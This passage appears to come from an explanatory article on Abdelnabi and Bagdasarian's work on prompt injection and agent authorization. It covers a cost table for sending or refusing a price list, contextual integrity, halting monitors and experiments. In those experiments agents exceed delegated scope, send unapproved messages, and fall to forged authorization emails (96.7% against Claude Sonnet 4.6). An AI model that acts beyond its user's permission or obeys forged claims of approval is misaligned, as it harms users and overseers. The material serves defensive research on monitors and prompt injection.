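| Rule | Successful attacks | Wrongful refusals | Total cost if a leak costs $1,000 | Total cost if a leak costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send (p = 1) | 20 | 0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
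| Send half the time (p = 0.5) | 10 | 490 | $34,500 | $124,500 |
| Always refuse (p = 0) | 0 | 980 | $49,000 | $49,000 |

If a leak costs $1,000, the company should send the list, because the 2% rate of fraud is below the threshold of 4.8%. If a leak costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the company should refuse. The rate of fraud can also rise, because attackers who learn that the agent always sends the list will make more requests. With 980 genuine requests and a $1,000 leak, sending the list is no longer worth the risk once there are more than 49 fraudulent requests.

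Checking with the head of purchasing can be better than either rule. If each call costs $10 and always gets the right answer, checking all 1,000 requests costs $10,000, less than any total in the table. The theorem also no longer applies after the call, because the two situations then produce different observations.

### What makes an action appropriate

The theorem assumes that an action is appropriate in one situation and not in the other. To explain what this means, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of its social context, not that it stays secret. For example, coworkers don't normally ask each other about their salaries, but the tax authority requires people to report what they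 earn.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each norm with five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to information. For the vendor's request, they would be:

| Parameter | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Sender (for an agent, whoever made the request) | The vendor's Alice |
| Recipient | The vendor |
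| Subject, whose information or interests are involved | The company |
| Type of information or action | Emailing the confidential price list |
| Transmission principle, the condition that permits the flow | Approval by the head of purchasing |

Many prompt injections supply a false value for one of these parameters. A message that imitates the system's instructions gives a false sender, and Alice's lie gives a false approval. An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and argue that the action is justified, for instance because an important client will leave if nobody answers, which may be true.

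Formal logic can express some of these norms. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) uses it to write norms that refer to past and future actions. Written this way, "Send the price list only after an approval" is a safety property, which a halting monitor can enforce if approvals are recorded. A halting monitor can't enforce a norm that requires someone to do something afterwards, because it can only stop the agent. In both cases, the logic can't establish whether the head of purchasing really made that phone call.

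Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, warn that research on language models often uses contextual integrity without its basic tenets, which can lead to wrong conclusions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do stretch the theory, applying it to any action an agent might take, while Nissenbaum's subject is the flow of personal information. This doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any definition of "appropriate." It matters more for their experiments, where someone had to decide which actions counted as violations.

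### Scope, history and mixed requests

Two of the experiments involve no attacker. They test whether an agent stays within what its user delegated.

In the first, a user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from another person, without listing what is excluded. That person later makes a request outside the agreed scope. In some runs, the agent has first handled between one and ten legitimate requests from the same person. The table shows how often the agent carried out the request it should have refused, over 300 scenarios:

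| Model | No earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests when they had a history, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. The earlier requests apparently helped them infer where the user's permission ended. Some of the boundaries were debatable, since 82 scenarios involved a different action of similar risk. But 129 involved destructive actions, impersonation or sending out private data, so a narrow reading of the user's words can't explain all of the high rates.

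History is still weak protection against an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that someone who shapes the early requests could teach the agent a wider scope than the user intended.

The second experiment tests whether authorization for one request spreads to another. A colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks the agent for two things. One is an internal task the user has authorized, such as creating a ticket. The other is a message to the outsider, such as confirming a deal, which the user has not approved. In 100 scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

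A monitor could have stopped the remaining 12%, because "no email outside the company without approval" is a simple safety property. These failures are mistakes of judgement by the models and don't show that the right answer was unknowable.

The same is true of a third experiment, in which an attacking model tried to make an email assistant send a message when the user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacker had three separate series of 15 attempts, and wrote emails with false claims of authorization, often disguised as an earlier message from the user. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The best emails also worked unchanged against three other models in 63–93% of cases.

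These numbers are a strong argument against relying on a model's judgement alone. But the assistant had instructions not to ask the user before sending, and it couldn't search the user's sent mail for the supposed message. Either check would have exposed many of the forgeries. A monitor with a policy derived from the user's request would have blocked all of these emails, because summarising an inbox doesn't require permission to send email.

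### How far the theorem reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim in their abstract that "an adversary can always construct a context" in which a blocked action appears legitimate, but their theorem applies only if two indistinguishable situations exist. They state that it doesn't prove such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies.

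They also grant that signatures, external records and questions to the user can remove some pairs. Each has gaps. A digital signature can prove that the vendor's Alice wrote the email, but not that her claim about the phone call is true. A record of approvals settles that question if the head of purchasing always uses it. The user can often settle it if they know the answer and pay attention. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each check covers only some of them. That is a good reason to expect some ambiguity to remain, but it doesn't show that the ambiguity affects important actions.

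The theorem still allows a guarantee of security. A strict monitor can act only when the verified evidence z is enough by itself to establish that the action is appropriate. If z is correct, no fraudulent situation can have the same evidence, so no attack succeeds. In every ambiguous case, this monitor sets p = 0 and therefore refuses some legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that explicit limits can eliminate violations but make the agent less useful, and CaMeL's failure on tasks that need replanning shows how large that loss can be. The theorem rules out a monitor that stops every attack and never refuses a legitimate request when the two look the same.

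The Kairos results suggest that attackers' instructions rarely looked the same as genuine ones in AgentDojo's standard attacks, where the oracle's approvals caused no measurable rise in successful attacks. The problem is bigger when the user tells the agent to follow a document, because an attacker's instruction can then look just like a genuine one.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work more independently, though their experiments don't measure this. The prediction is plausible because such agents will deal with more strangers and ask fewer questions. Organizations also have some control over how many cases are ambiguous. For example, an agent has nothing to check when the head of purchasing approves a request by phone, but an ordinary rule can decide the case if the approval is recorded in a database that the vendor can't write to.
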